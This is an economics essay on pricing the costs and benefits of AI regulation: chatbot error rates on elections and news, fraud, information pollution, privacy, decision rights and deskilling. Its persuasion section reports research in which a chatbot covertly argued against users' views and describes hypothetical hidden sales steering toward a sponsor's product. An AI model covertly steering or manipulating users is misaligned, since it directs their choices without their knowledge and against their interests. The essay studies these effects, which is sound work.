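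That calculation still ignores that a tool's value to one user can depend on whether others use it. Suppose a government considers a rule that AI tools must give pupils under 18 hints instead of finished answers. Parents might say that restricting only their own child would cost them $5 a month, because the child would fall behind, but that restricting every pupil would be worth $3 a month to them. With ten million pupils, the rule would produce a loss of $600 million a year based on the first answer and a gain of $360 million based on the second. The agency should use the second answer because the rule would bind every pupil. These figures are invented, but researchers could easily add the second question to any survey that already includes the first.

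Analysts can make a related mistake when they value design features. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand for its platform by making things worse for non-users, for example by hiding comments from people without an account. If a regulator bans such a feature, users will accept less money to leave the platform. An analyst who looks only at individual valuations will record this drop as a loss to consumers, even though nobody's experience of the platform has got worse and non-users are better off.

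### Counting the same hour twice

The amount a user would accept to give up an AI tool already includes every benefit she knows she gets from it. Suppose a woman wants $30 to go without the tool for a month because it saves her an hour of paperwork, worth $20.27 at the US health department's rate, and because she enjoys using it. The enjoyment must then be worth the other $9.73. If an analyst adds $20.27 for the time saved to the $30, the total of $50.27 counts the hour twice.

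The amount users would accept to go without AI can be checked against the value of the time it saves them. The median user would accept $11.48 a month, which equals about 34 minutes at $20.27 an hour, and the mean of $124.50 equals about six hours. But workers who used generative AI in Bick and colleagues' seven-country survey said it saved them 1.9 hours a week, or more than eight hours a month. If they kept that time for themselves, it would be worth about $167 a month, more than ten times the median amount.

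Part of the gap could be because many AI users don't use it for work and because some workers surely overestimate the time they save. The most important reason is probably that employers get much of the benefit. A clerk who is given more reports to write when AI speeds up her work has little reason to ask for compensation if she loses the tool. Her valuation covers only what she keeps, such as an earlier finish or an easier day. In the March 2026 survey, people who used AI for work valued it more than other users did, but only by $9.10 a month at the median.

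An analyst can add the employer's gain to consumer surplus, but not the value of the worker's own time, which consumer surplus already includes. She therefore has to divide the hours saved between employer and worker first. For tools that people use at home, she can use either consumer surplus or hours saved, but not both. Consumer surplus is better for a rule that affects access to AI as a whole, because it also covers enjoyment and better results. Hours saved are better for a rule that slows one task, because somebody can time the task.

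Both figures omit effects that users do not know about or that fall on other people, so an analyst can add those effects without double counting. The loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured is probably one of these effects, if people did not notice it when they named their price.

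## The cost of worse information

Users may not know how often an AI tool misleads them. Someone who drops a valid insurance claim because a chatbot told her it was hopeless may never learn that the answer was wrong, in which case the mistake does not lower the sum she would want for giving up the chatbot. Analysts have to estimate losses like hers separately.

No single valuation method covers every way AI can make information worse. The harm from a wrong answer is whatever the user loses by acting on it. Fraud with a cloned voice costs victims the money they send, and other people have to go to the trouble of protecting themselves. Damage to the news and reference sites that everybody uses is harder to price because it is an externality. Persuasion is a separate problem because a chatbot can steer people with true statements.

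### What a correct answer is worth

In decision theory, information is worth what it adds to the result of a choice:

value of information = expected payoff of the best choice with the information − expected payoff of the best choice without it

Suppose an insurer rejects a woman's claim for $500. An appeal would cost her $100 in time and fees and would succeed only if the claim is valid, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If she appeals without advice, her expected gain is 0.5 × $500 − $100 = $150, compared with nothing if she gives up.

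Now suppose she asks a chatbot that gives the right answer with probability *q*, whether or not the claim is valid. If she does what it tells her, she gains $400 when the claim is valid and the answer is right, and loses $100 when the claim is invalid and the answer is wrong. Her expected payoff is

0.5 × *q* × $400 − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $100 = $250*q* − $50

Subtracting the $150 she could expect without advice gives the value of following the chatbot, $250*q* − $200.

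| Chatbot's accuracy | Value if she knows the accuracy | Value if she always follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 95% | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| 90% | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 80% | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | $0 | −$25.00 |
| 60% | $0 | −$50.00 |

Each percentage point of lost accuracy costs her $2.50 until accuracy falls to 80%. At that level, a claim the chatbot calls invalid still has a one in five chance of being valid, and appealing it breaks even. Below 80%, she does better to appeal whatever the chatbot tells her. Further errors then cost her nothing if she knows how unreliable it is, but if she follows its advice, she ends up worse off than if she had never asked.

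The gap between these two users grows with the stakes. If the claim is for $5,000 and an appeal still costs $100, the chatbot's advice is worth following only if it is right more than 98% of the time. When its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, a woman who follows its advice loses $250, while one who appeals regardless loses nothing.

Checking also limits the loss. If an hour on the phone to a free advice service would settle the $500 claim for certain, the call costs her $20.27 in time at the US health department's rate. She should call whenever the chatbot is less than about 92% accurate, and its errors then no longer affect her. But few people check. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links.

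For a whole population, the loss from errors is roughly

questions asked × rise in error rate × share of users who act on the answer × average loss per spoiled decision

Agencies already have prices for the last term when the loss is money, time or health. They need new evidence for the other three.

### How often the answers are wrong

Studies have found error rates from about 5% to nearly 50%, largely because they count different things as errors. In a study published by EBU (2025), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, journalists judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 45% had at least one significant issue, including 31% with serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution. The share with major accuracy problems was 20%, which is the better figure for estimating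 how often a reader comes away believing something false. EBU and BBC found that, among answers judged by BBC journalists, the share with significant issues had fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

A rise in errors can also come with a rise in correct answers, if chatbots refuse fewer questions. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. This change may have helped users who can tell which answers to doubt, but it probably didn't help those who believe every answer, because a refusal at least left them to look elsewhere.

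The American midterm elections in November 2026 produced the most detailed evidence. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections in a study by Forum AI contained a factual error. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models on practical questions about voting in ten states. Of the English answers, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete. One model gave the wrong date for election day twice. The researchers asked each question only once and chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the rates are probably higher than a typical voter would see.

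Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a larger test by her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The test put questions from popular Google searches to seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong on one in three of these questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. These figures come from an interim report that the nonprofit issued before its full methodology.

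Gardner also reports that only 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to the polls on the wrong day. This is the figure to use in the formula, because more than half of the wrong answers would not have changed what anyone did. Suppose a million people ask such a question, a quarter of them check the answer, and the rest act on it. About 44,000 would be misled, and if each wasted an hour, the loss would be $0.9 million. The larger harm is that some would not vote at all. No agency has a value for a lost vote, though break-even analysis can show how high that value would have to be to justify a rule.

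An average error rate also doesn't show which users get the errors. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones, and every model did worse in Spanish. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, versus 14% of the same questions in English. If Spanish speakers have fewer other sources of information, each failure harms them more.

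### What people would otherwise have found

A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time is an improvement if people would otherwise have been wrong 15% of the time. In the example of the $500 claim, this improvement is worth $12.50 per question. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the same point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), noting that few voters would spend hours in a county office researching their options. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI, but that the tools were becoming more accurate.

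Few tests compare chatbots with the alternative. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one that did. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also failed to challenge a story less often than the search engines did, although a search counted as a failure only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. That standard favored search, since a user may click on the wrong link, so the chatbots' advantage is probably real. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google objected that the questions were rare ones, which is a fair point about the size of the benefit but does not change the ranking.

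Even an accurate chatbot may not lead to better decisions. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted those models named one at most about 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used their usual sources. The users left out details or misread the replies. The models date from 2024 and newer chatbots may ask better questions, but the *q* in the formula should still measure what the user concludes.

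Other experiments have found clear gains. Macdonald (2026) reports that Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 to discuss their priorities with a chatbot that knew the parties' positions, and found that this greatly increased their knowledge. An analyst who counted only AI errors would miss this benefit, but it is hard to value in money because one better-informed voter rarely changes an election's outcome, and most of the benefit from an informed electorate goes to other people.

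The right comparison also depends on the rule. If a rule would remove a chatbot, the analyst should compare its accuracy with that of whatever people would use instead. If a rule would make companies check their chatbots' answers about voting, the analyst should compare the chatbot with and without the checks, and the quality of search results matters much less.

### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is easier to price because victims lose money. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That year it emerged that a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The criminals gain what the victims lose, but analysts generally don't count gains from crime as benefits.

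Reported losses can greatly understate the harm, because they leave out the time and money people spend protecting themselves. Suppose a bank's customers lose $3 million a year to callers pretending to be relatives. Cheap voice cloning would raise this to $15 million, so the bank starts to confirm large payments by phone, and the losses rise to only $4.5 million. But each call takes two minutes, and five million customers get two a year, which takes 333,000 hours of their time, worth $6.8 million at $20.27 an hour. With the extra $1.5 million in losses, voice cloning costs $8.3 million a year, and an analyst who counted only the losses would miss more than four fifths of it.

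The amount of fraud due to AI is much harder to estimate. Few victims know whether a voice was cloned, and many would have fallen for a human caller. California's cybercrime estimate had a similar weakness. A researcher could compare losses before and after a bank starts detecting cloned voices, which would at least show how much that measure prevents.

### When the sources get worse

AI answers depend on reporters, hobbyists and officials who publish what they know. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote before the midterms for addresses across the United States. The chatbots frequently gave incorrect information, often because they were already relying on websites that also appeared to have been produced with help from AI.

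Human sources may also be shrinking. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites evidence that visits to trusted news sites and closely moderated platforms have fallen significantly as chatbots have spread. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, Americans clicked on an ordinary link in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and 15% of those that did not. The two groups of searches may differ, since Google may show summaries more often for simple questions. Wikipedia reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year.

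The strongest evidence on contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get a faster answer, but the answer isn't posted for others to read.

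Lost traffic is a poor measure of lost welfare. Suppose a local news site earns two cents a visit and loses five million visits a year because readers get its stories from AI summaries. The site loses $100,000, and its readers save the time they would have spent there, which might be worth more than the site's loss. But the site can no longer afford one or two of its reporters, and nobody learns about the planning scandal they would have uncovered. To put a dollar value on the harm, an analyst would have to know which stories disappear and what they would have changed, and neither can be learned from traffic figures.

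Economists could instead ask what people would pay for accurate news or for less AI content. The evidence so far is thin and indirect. In an experiment by Filipe Campante and colleagues, some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* learned how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI images. Those readers trusted the news less, including the newspaper itself, but they visited its site 2.5% more often soon afterwards, and 1.1% more of them were still subscribers five months later. So people value a trustworthy source a little more when they worry about fakes. But when Felix Chopra and colleagues offered American Democrats a newsletter from a source on their own side, fact-checking it hardly raised demand, although readers thought it more accurate.

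Adding up what individuals would pay also undercounts the value of this kind of good. A subscriber pays for what she reads, but her neighbours also gain when a newspaper exposes a corrupt mayor, even if they never read it. Her willingness to pay (WTP) for a subscription is therefore only a lower bound on the newspaper's value. A better survey would ask whether she would accept a $20 tax if everyone paid it and all AI content carried a label, much as economists asked students about leaving TikTok together. Her answer would still depend on her guess about what labels achieve. Surveys about the state of information today do not isolate AI's effect either. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that many Americans struggle to work out what is true, but politics and social media made this difficult long before chatbots did.

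### Two models of information pollution

Economists and biologists have built models of how AI content could make everyone worse off. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, study people who work in pairs on a shared product, such as a report. Each person can do her half by hand, use AI or do nothing, and the two split the benefit equally. AI takes less effort. Its work starts out as good as a person's, but becomes worse as more people use it:

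*a* = *b* − *m* × *x*

Here *b* is the benefit of a product made by hand, *a* is the benefit of one made with AI, and *x* is the share of people using AI. The constant *m* measures model collapse, the loss of quality when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

In one of their numerical examples, the benefit *b* is 4.5, work by hand takes 2 units of effort, work with AI takes 1.5, and *m* is 2. Without AI, everybody works by hand and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. AI saves 0.5 in effort, so people switch to it until half of them use it. At that point an AI contribution has lost 1 in value, but the user bears only half of that loss and her partner bears the rest. Her share of the loss equals the effort she saves, so nobody has a reason to change. Average welfare has fallen to 2.25, which is 10% lower than without AI.

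Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers welfare when people would have done the task anyway and end up with a mixture of AI and human work. The proof holds even if quality does not fall linearly. But the size and direction of the effect depend on *m*. With costs and benefit held fixed, an *m* of 0.4 leads everybody to use AI and raises welfare by 0.1. An *m* of 1 lowers welfare by 0.5, and an *m* of 10 lowers it by only 0.05, because AI becomes so poor that few people use it. Nobody has estimated *m* for any real task, and the costs and benefit used here are illustrative too.

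Baumann and colleagues' model also assumes that AI work is never better than human work, and that developers cannot filter their training data or go back to an earlier AI model. A company whose new AI model was worse could keep selling the old one, which would limit the damage. AI models have improved steadily while AI text has spread across the web. Their model is a better fit for news and other work that has to keep up with events, since an old AI model goes out of date. Baumann and colleagues go too far when they conclude that society would be better off without AI in any job that keeps some human activity. People and AI can also share a job because they are good at different parts of it, which their model leaves out.

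In Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, the harm comes from clutter. A consumer who buys something of quality *q* at price *p* gets

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*)

where θ is how much she cares about quality, *D* is the volume of AI content, η is a scaling factor and β is how much the clutter bothers her. Everybody in the market pays the last term, including people who buy only human work, because they too have to search through the AI content. Cheap AI brings prices down but increases *D*, so its overall effect depends on β.

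Zhang and Zhang show that welfare rises steadily with AI content when β is 0.5 and falls sharply when it is 2.5 or more. They set β at 2.0 for their main simulation, explaining that they chose this value to produce a curve on which welfare rises and then falls. The simulation therefore can't be evidence that the real curve has that shape. In their baseline comparison, total welfare more than triples after AI arrives, from 0.264 to 0.952. They report that average prices fall by 72%, but the prices and market shares they list imply a fall of about 42%.

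They propose a tax on each unit of AI content equal to the extra clutter it causes, βη ÷ (1 + η*D*). If η is 1 and AI content has the 35.4% market share they report, the tax is 1.48 when β is 2.0 and 0.37 when β is 0.5. Their AI content sells for 1.10, so the tax would more than double the price in the first case and raise it by a third in the second. A government would need to measure β to set such a tax.

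It seems feasible to measure something like β by timing people as they look up the same facts with and without AI pages in their search results. If 200 million people each made 1,000 searches a year and AI pages added five seconds to each search, the loss would be 278 million hours a year, or $5.6 billion at $20.27 an hour. The five-second figure is invented, and the true one could be negative if some AI pages answer the question faster. The experiment would miss articles that nobody writes because the sites that would have paid for them have closed.

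## Lost privacy, control and freedom of choice

People worry that companies will read what they type, that chatbots will manipulate them, that software will make decisions about them, and that they will forget how to do things for themselves. These are different harms with different evidence behind them, though critics call all of them a loss of autonomy.

Losing privacy, control or freedom of choice can harm a person instrumentally, by leaving her with a worse outcome. It can also harm her intrinsically, because the choice is no longer hers, even if the outcome is just as good.

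| Loss | Example | Instrumental cost | Intrinsic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data without real consent | A company keeps a user's messages about her debts | A lender learns of them and charges her more | Strangers know what she meant to keep private |
| Decision without appeal | Software rejects her benefit claim | A wrong refusal stands | Nobody hears her side |
| Manipulation | A chatbot steers her to a sponsor's loan | She pays too much | Somebody else directed her choice |
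| Lost skill | A nurse stops working out doses herself | She makes mistakes when the software fails | She can no longer do something she took pride in |

Analysts can estimate many instrumental costs from existing prices. Suppose software wrongly rejects 4,000 benefit claims a year, each mistake costs the claimant $1,500, and a human appeal would correct half of them. A right of appeal is then worth $3 million a year, before the cost of hearing the appeals. That sum includes nothing for claimants whom the software rejected correctly but who wanted somebody to listen. Economists have used experiments to price intrinsic costs like theirs.

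### Two dollars for privacy

In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases on it to the shopper's name. Some women received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, while others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups had the same choice, so economic theory predicts that the same share of each group would end up with the anonymous card.

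Among women who started with a $10 anonymous card, 52.1% kept it rather than switch to a $12 card that was not anonymous. Among those who started with the $12 card, only 9.7% gave up $2 to become anonymous. The share choosing the anonymous card fell in between among women who started with neither. In another group, the anonymous card was worth more, and 95.7% chose it, so shoppers understood the offer.

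The women who already had privacy chose whether to give it up for money, a test of willingness to accept (WTA), while the others chose whether to pay for it, a test of willingness to pay (WTP). Suppose a rule would keep the purchases of 100 million people private, and an analyst counts $2 for each person who would choose privacy at that price. The benefit is $104 million if people start with privacy and $19 million if they don't. Both are lower bounds, because the experiment tested only one sum and some women would have refused much more than $2.

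Acquisti and colleagues point out that the gap could reinforce itself. People who feel they have little privacy ask less for their data, and after giving it away they feel they have even less privacy. A company that collects data by default therefore lowers the measured value of privacy, and with it the estimated benefit of a rule to restore it. If an agency relied on willingness to pay, that estimate might fall the longer it waited to regulate.

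They also quote a suggestion from Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, that sellers may ask for a lot to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers may offer little because they refuse to accept that they were entitled to less privacy. If he is right, some of these answers are protests, and neither WTP nor WTA measures how much people value the privacy itself.

### The price of keeping staff out of a chat

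Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, put prices on how AI companies handle data. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. In June she surveyed 1,999 American AI users, who each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

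Because Zou varied the features and the price independently, she could estimate how much each affected people's choices. The value of a guarantee is then

effect of the guarantee on choice ÷ effect of one dollar on choice

A guarantee that nobody would review conversations made people about 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra dollar in price made them about 1 point less likely.

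| Guarantee | Average value per month | For tasks that are not sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little difference | Little difference |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Zou notes that public debate concentrates on training, the practice users would pay least to avoid. If there are about 115 million American users, as in the survey of consumer surplus, the guarantee against human review would be worth $15.5 billion a year and the guarantee against training $4.1 billion. An agency could count only part of either sum as a benefit of a rule, since some companies would offer the guarantee anyway.

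The $11.20 is probably too high. In the surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median user would give up all AI tools for a month for $11.48. The two figures are different kinds of average, but a typical user is unlikely to value a guarantee about staff as much as the tool itself. Only 18% of Zou's respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. A choice experiment also shows privacy beside the price on every screen, and Acquisti and colleagues cite research in which shoppers paid extra for privacy only when the seller made it conspicuous.

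Users' behaviour is no better as evidence, because about 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The sum users would accept to give up AI reflects only what they know about, so an analyst should add a separate privacy loss for the users who don't know.

### What a decision is worth to the person who makes it

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the value of making a decision from the value of its results. Students in Zurich played in pairs. One student in each pair owned a project whose chance of success depended on how much effort the person in control paid for. The owner could keep control or hand it to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort her partner would have to commit to before she would do so. At that minimum, she found keeping control and handing it over equally attractive.

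Bartling and colleagues later turned the two options into lotteries, with the same odds and payoffs but no decision to make, and measured how much cash each was worth to the student. Suppose she valued the lottery that matched keeping control at $48 and the one that matched handing it over at $56. She had valued the two options equally when one came with control, so control itself must have been worth $8 to her. That is 17% of $48, about the average they found. Most of the students put a positive value on control.

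*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a follow-up in France and Japan, found that participants in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on decision rights. It tested whether they did so out of a desire for power over others, independence from others or self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If that holds generally, people may mind handing a decision to software as much as handing it to a person, because they rely less on themselves in either case.

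Evidence on AI also suggests that people value control, but it is weaker. In the negotiation experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, even though full delegation may have earned them more. The researchers describe this evidence of a control premium as suggestive. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) found that participants who set prices for imaginary firms delegated more to an algorithm when they could override it. A rule that requires an override option might therefore protect control without discouraging people from using AI.

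People are glad to be rid of many decisions, so adding 17% to the cost of every decision that AI takes over would be a mistake. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each area, by how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none". The median respondent would pay $10 once or $5 a month for an automated version of a task, and about 30% of these answers were zero.

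These payments measure what people gain by handing over a task, minus the value they place on any control they lose. Many respondents wanted to delegate the work but keep the final say. One wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, but a one-point difference in trust mattered about six times as much as a one-point difference in that fear. So people seem to hold on to tasks mainly because they doubt AI will do them well, an instrumental reason that may weaken as AI improves.

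### Preferences that the product has changed

All these methods take people's preferences as given, but a persuasive product can change them. Suppose a woman values a chatbot's $20-a-month premium plan at $5 a month, and the chatbot persuades her that it is worth $20. If she subscribes, an analyst who surveys her afterwards will find no harm because she now breaks even, although by her original valuation she loses $15 a month.

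*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how well AI persuades people who agree to a conversation. In four experiments with 6,923 participants, AI systems competed against crowd workers, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems moved opinions on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21p, and professional fundraisers by 7p.

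The AI systems had an advantage over the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and they lost their lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

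In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for their own purposes for four weeks. For eight more weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Support for the policy moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could be chance, although a broader index showed a small shift. A single conversation that openly argued the same case moved support by 21 points.

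Secret persuasion about basic income had little effect because the topic seldom came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot, 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This is reassuring about politics but less so about commerce, where someone who asks a chatbot which loan to take has raised the subject herself. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. This shifted attitudes about five times as much as the eight weeks of arguments about basic income, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

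An analyst can put a dollar value on the harm from a chatbot's hidden sales steering if she knows what buyers would have wanted without it. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about a purchase, and hidden steering leads 3% of them to pay $60 for something they would otherwise value at $40. The buyers lose $600,000 in total. If the product costs $50 to supply, the seller gains $300,000, so the net loss to society is also $300,000. A researcher could estimate the $40 by randomly giving some users a chatbot without the steering. She could also tell buyers about the steering afterwards and ask whether they want their money back.

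Political persuasion is harder to value, because nobody can say what a voter's opinion is worth or which of her opinions is the real one. If a policy analysis used support for basic income as evidence of the policy's benefits, a persuasion campaign that changed support would change the estimated benefits, even if nobody's circumstances had changed.

### Skills that people stop using

A chatbot can also change what its users are able to do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, participants solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of them, and the others solved 77%.

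In the first experiment the gap was 57% versus 74%, but the screening probably left weaker people in the AI group. In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Payment did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have done worse simply because they were annoyed at losing the help.

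Two other experiments suggest that price and design affect how much people rely on AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), cheaper AI requests led people to use more help on logic puzzles, and those who asked for help did worse without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on users' thinking led them to hand less of it to the AI. These studies were too short to show whether adults lose skills they have practised for years.

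The best-known evidence on professionals comes from Poland, where experienced doctors used AI to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After they began using AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study had only 19 doctors, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

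*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was no different from their rate before AI once the researchers adjusted for the patients they saw.

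The fall in the Polish study equals a 27% cut in the odds of finding an adenoma. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows a cut of up to 24%, so their results don't fit well with a loss as large as the Polish one. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growths.

To value lost skill, an analyst needs to know how often people will have to work without AI. If a clinic does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, loses its AI for 2% of them, and its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by six points, they will miss adenomas in 12 more patients. A randomised trial cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found that AI raised detection by about nine points, which would mean detecting adenomas in about 860 more patients across the other 9,800 procedures. But another trial found no gain from similar AI, in which case no extra detections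 would offset the 12 misses.

This calculation leaves out the work doctors do to check the AI in all 10,000 procedures. Sánchez reports that wrong advice from a model misled even doctors with training in AI. If doctors who lose skill also get worse at spotting such errors, far more than 12 patients could be harmed.

Lost skill also makes it harder to stop relying on AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who copy successful colleagues and whose skills grow with practice and fade with reliance on AI. Two groups with equal AI use and equal average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the experts are among the AI users. Once most people rely on AI, going back is costly. A regulator who plans to allow a tool now and withdraw it later if it performs badly should include that cost, although nobody has measured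 it.

People don't mind losing some skills. Most people who own calculators, for example, never want to do long division by hand again, so a regulator has no reason to count the loss of that skill as a harm. Children are a harder case because they give up practice before they can know how much they would have valued the skill.

### Choices that AI opens up

Blind people use AI to read their post and describe photographs, and people who write poorly in the local language use it to argue with a landlord. Someone who once needed a neighbour's help can now choose when to do these things and keep her bank letters private from the neighbour. She gives up some privacy to the AI company, but Zou's results suggest that many people mind a human reading their information more than a model reading it.

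If analysts count the loss of self-reliance's intrinsic value as a cost when AI takes over a decision, they should count the gain as a benefit when AI makes someone less dependent on others. Consumer surplus already includes much of this gain, but an estimate based on willingness to pay would understate it because many disabled people have low incomes.

Protections can also make AI harder for some people to use. A rule requiring AI agents to ask for approval at every step would suit respondents who wanted the final say, but it would burden a man with a severe tremor who uses an agent because every click is hard. Letting users choose how often to approve would protect control for both.

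### Price it, describe it or treat it as a right

The case for a price draws on Cass Sunstein's work on manipulation. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he describes it as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He thinks it fails to respect people's autonomy. He also thinks it usually makes them worse off, because manipulators know less about what is good for people than those people do themselves, and often have their own interests. Analysts can try to measure that loss of welfare, as in the example of the $60 product.

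Critics can object that a price for privacy that changes fivefold with the starting point reflects how the question was asked more than how much people value privacy. Supporters of pricing can reply that omitting the price also has consequences, as it did when California counted the removal of notices only as a saving. A range based on both WTP and WTA at least shows whether the difference between them could change the decision.

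Rachel Bayefsky argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2014 that American agencies should consider dignity but should generally describe it instead of pricing it. A 2011 executive order had allowed them to consider human dignity even when it was hard to quantify. Willingness to pay gives more weight to the dignity of people with more money, and it treats respect as something people buy, although others owe it to them.

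Critics answer that officials tend to overlook written descriptions presented alongside numbers, or use them to justify whatever they have already decided. That is a fair criticism of vague descriptions. An agency can instead state how many people will get no explanation, what kinds of decisions they face and what they can do about a mistake, so that officials can weigh those facts and courts can check them.

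European law treats some of these interests as rights. The AI Act requires public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe the groups at risk, the possible harms, the human oversight and the plan if something goes wrong. They do not have to subtract those harms from their savings. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would postpone the assessment requirement too.

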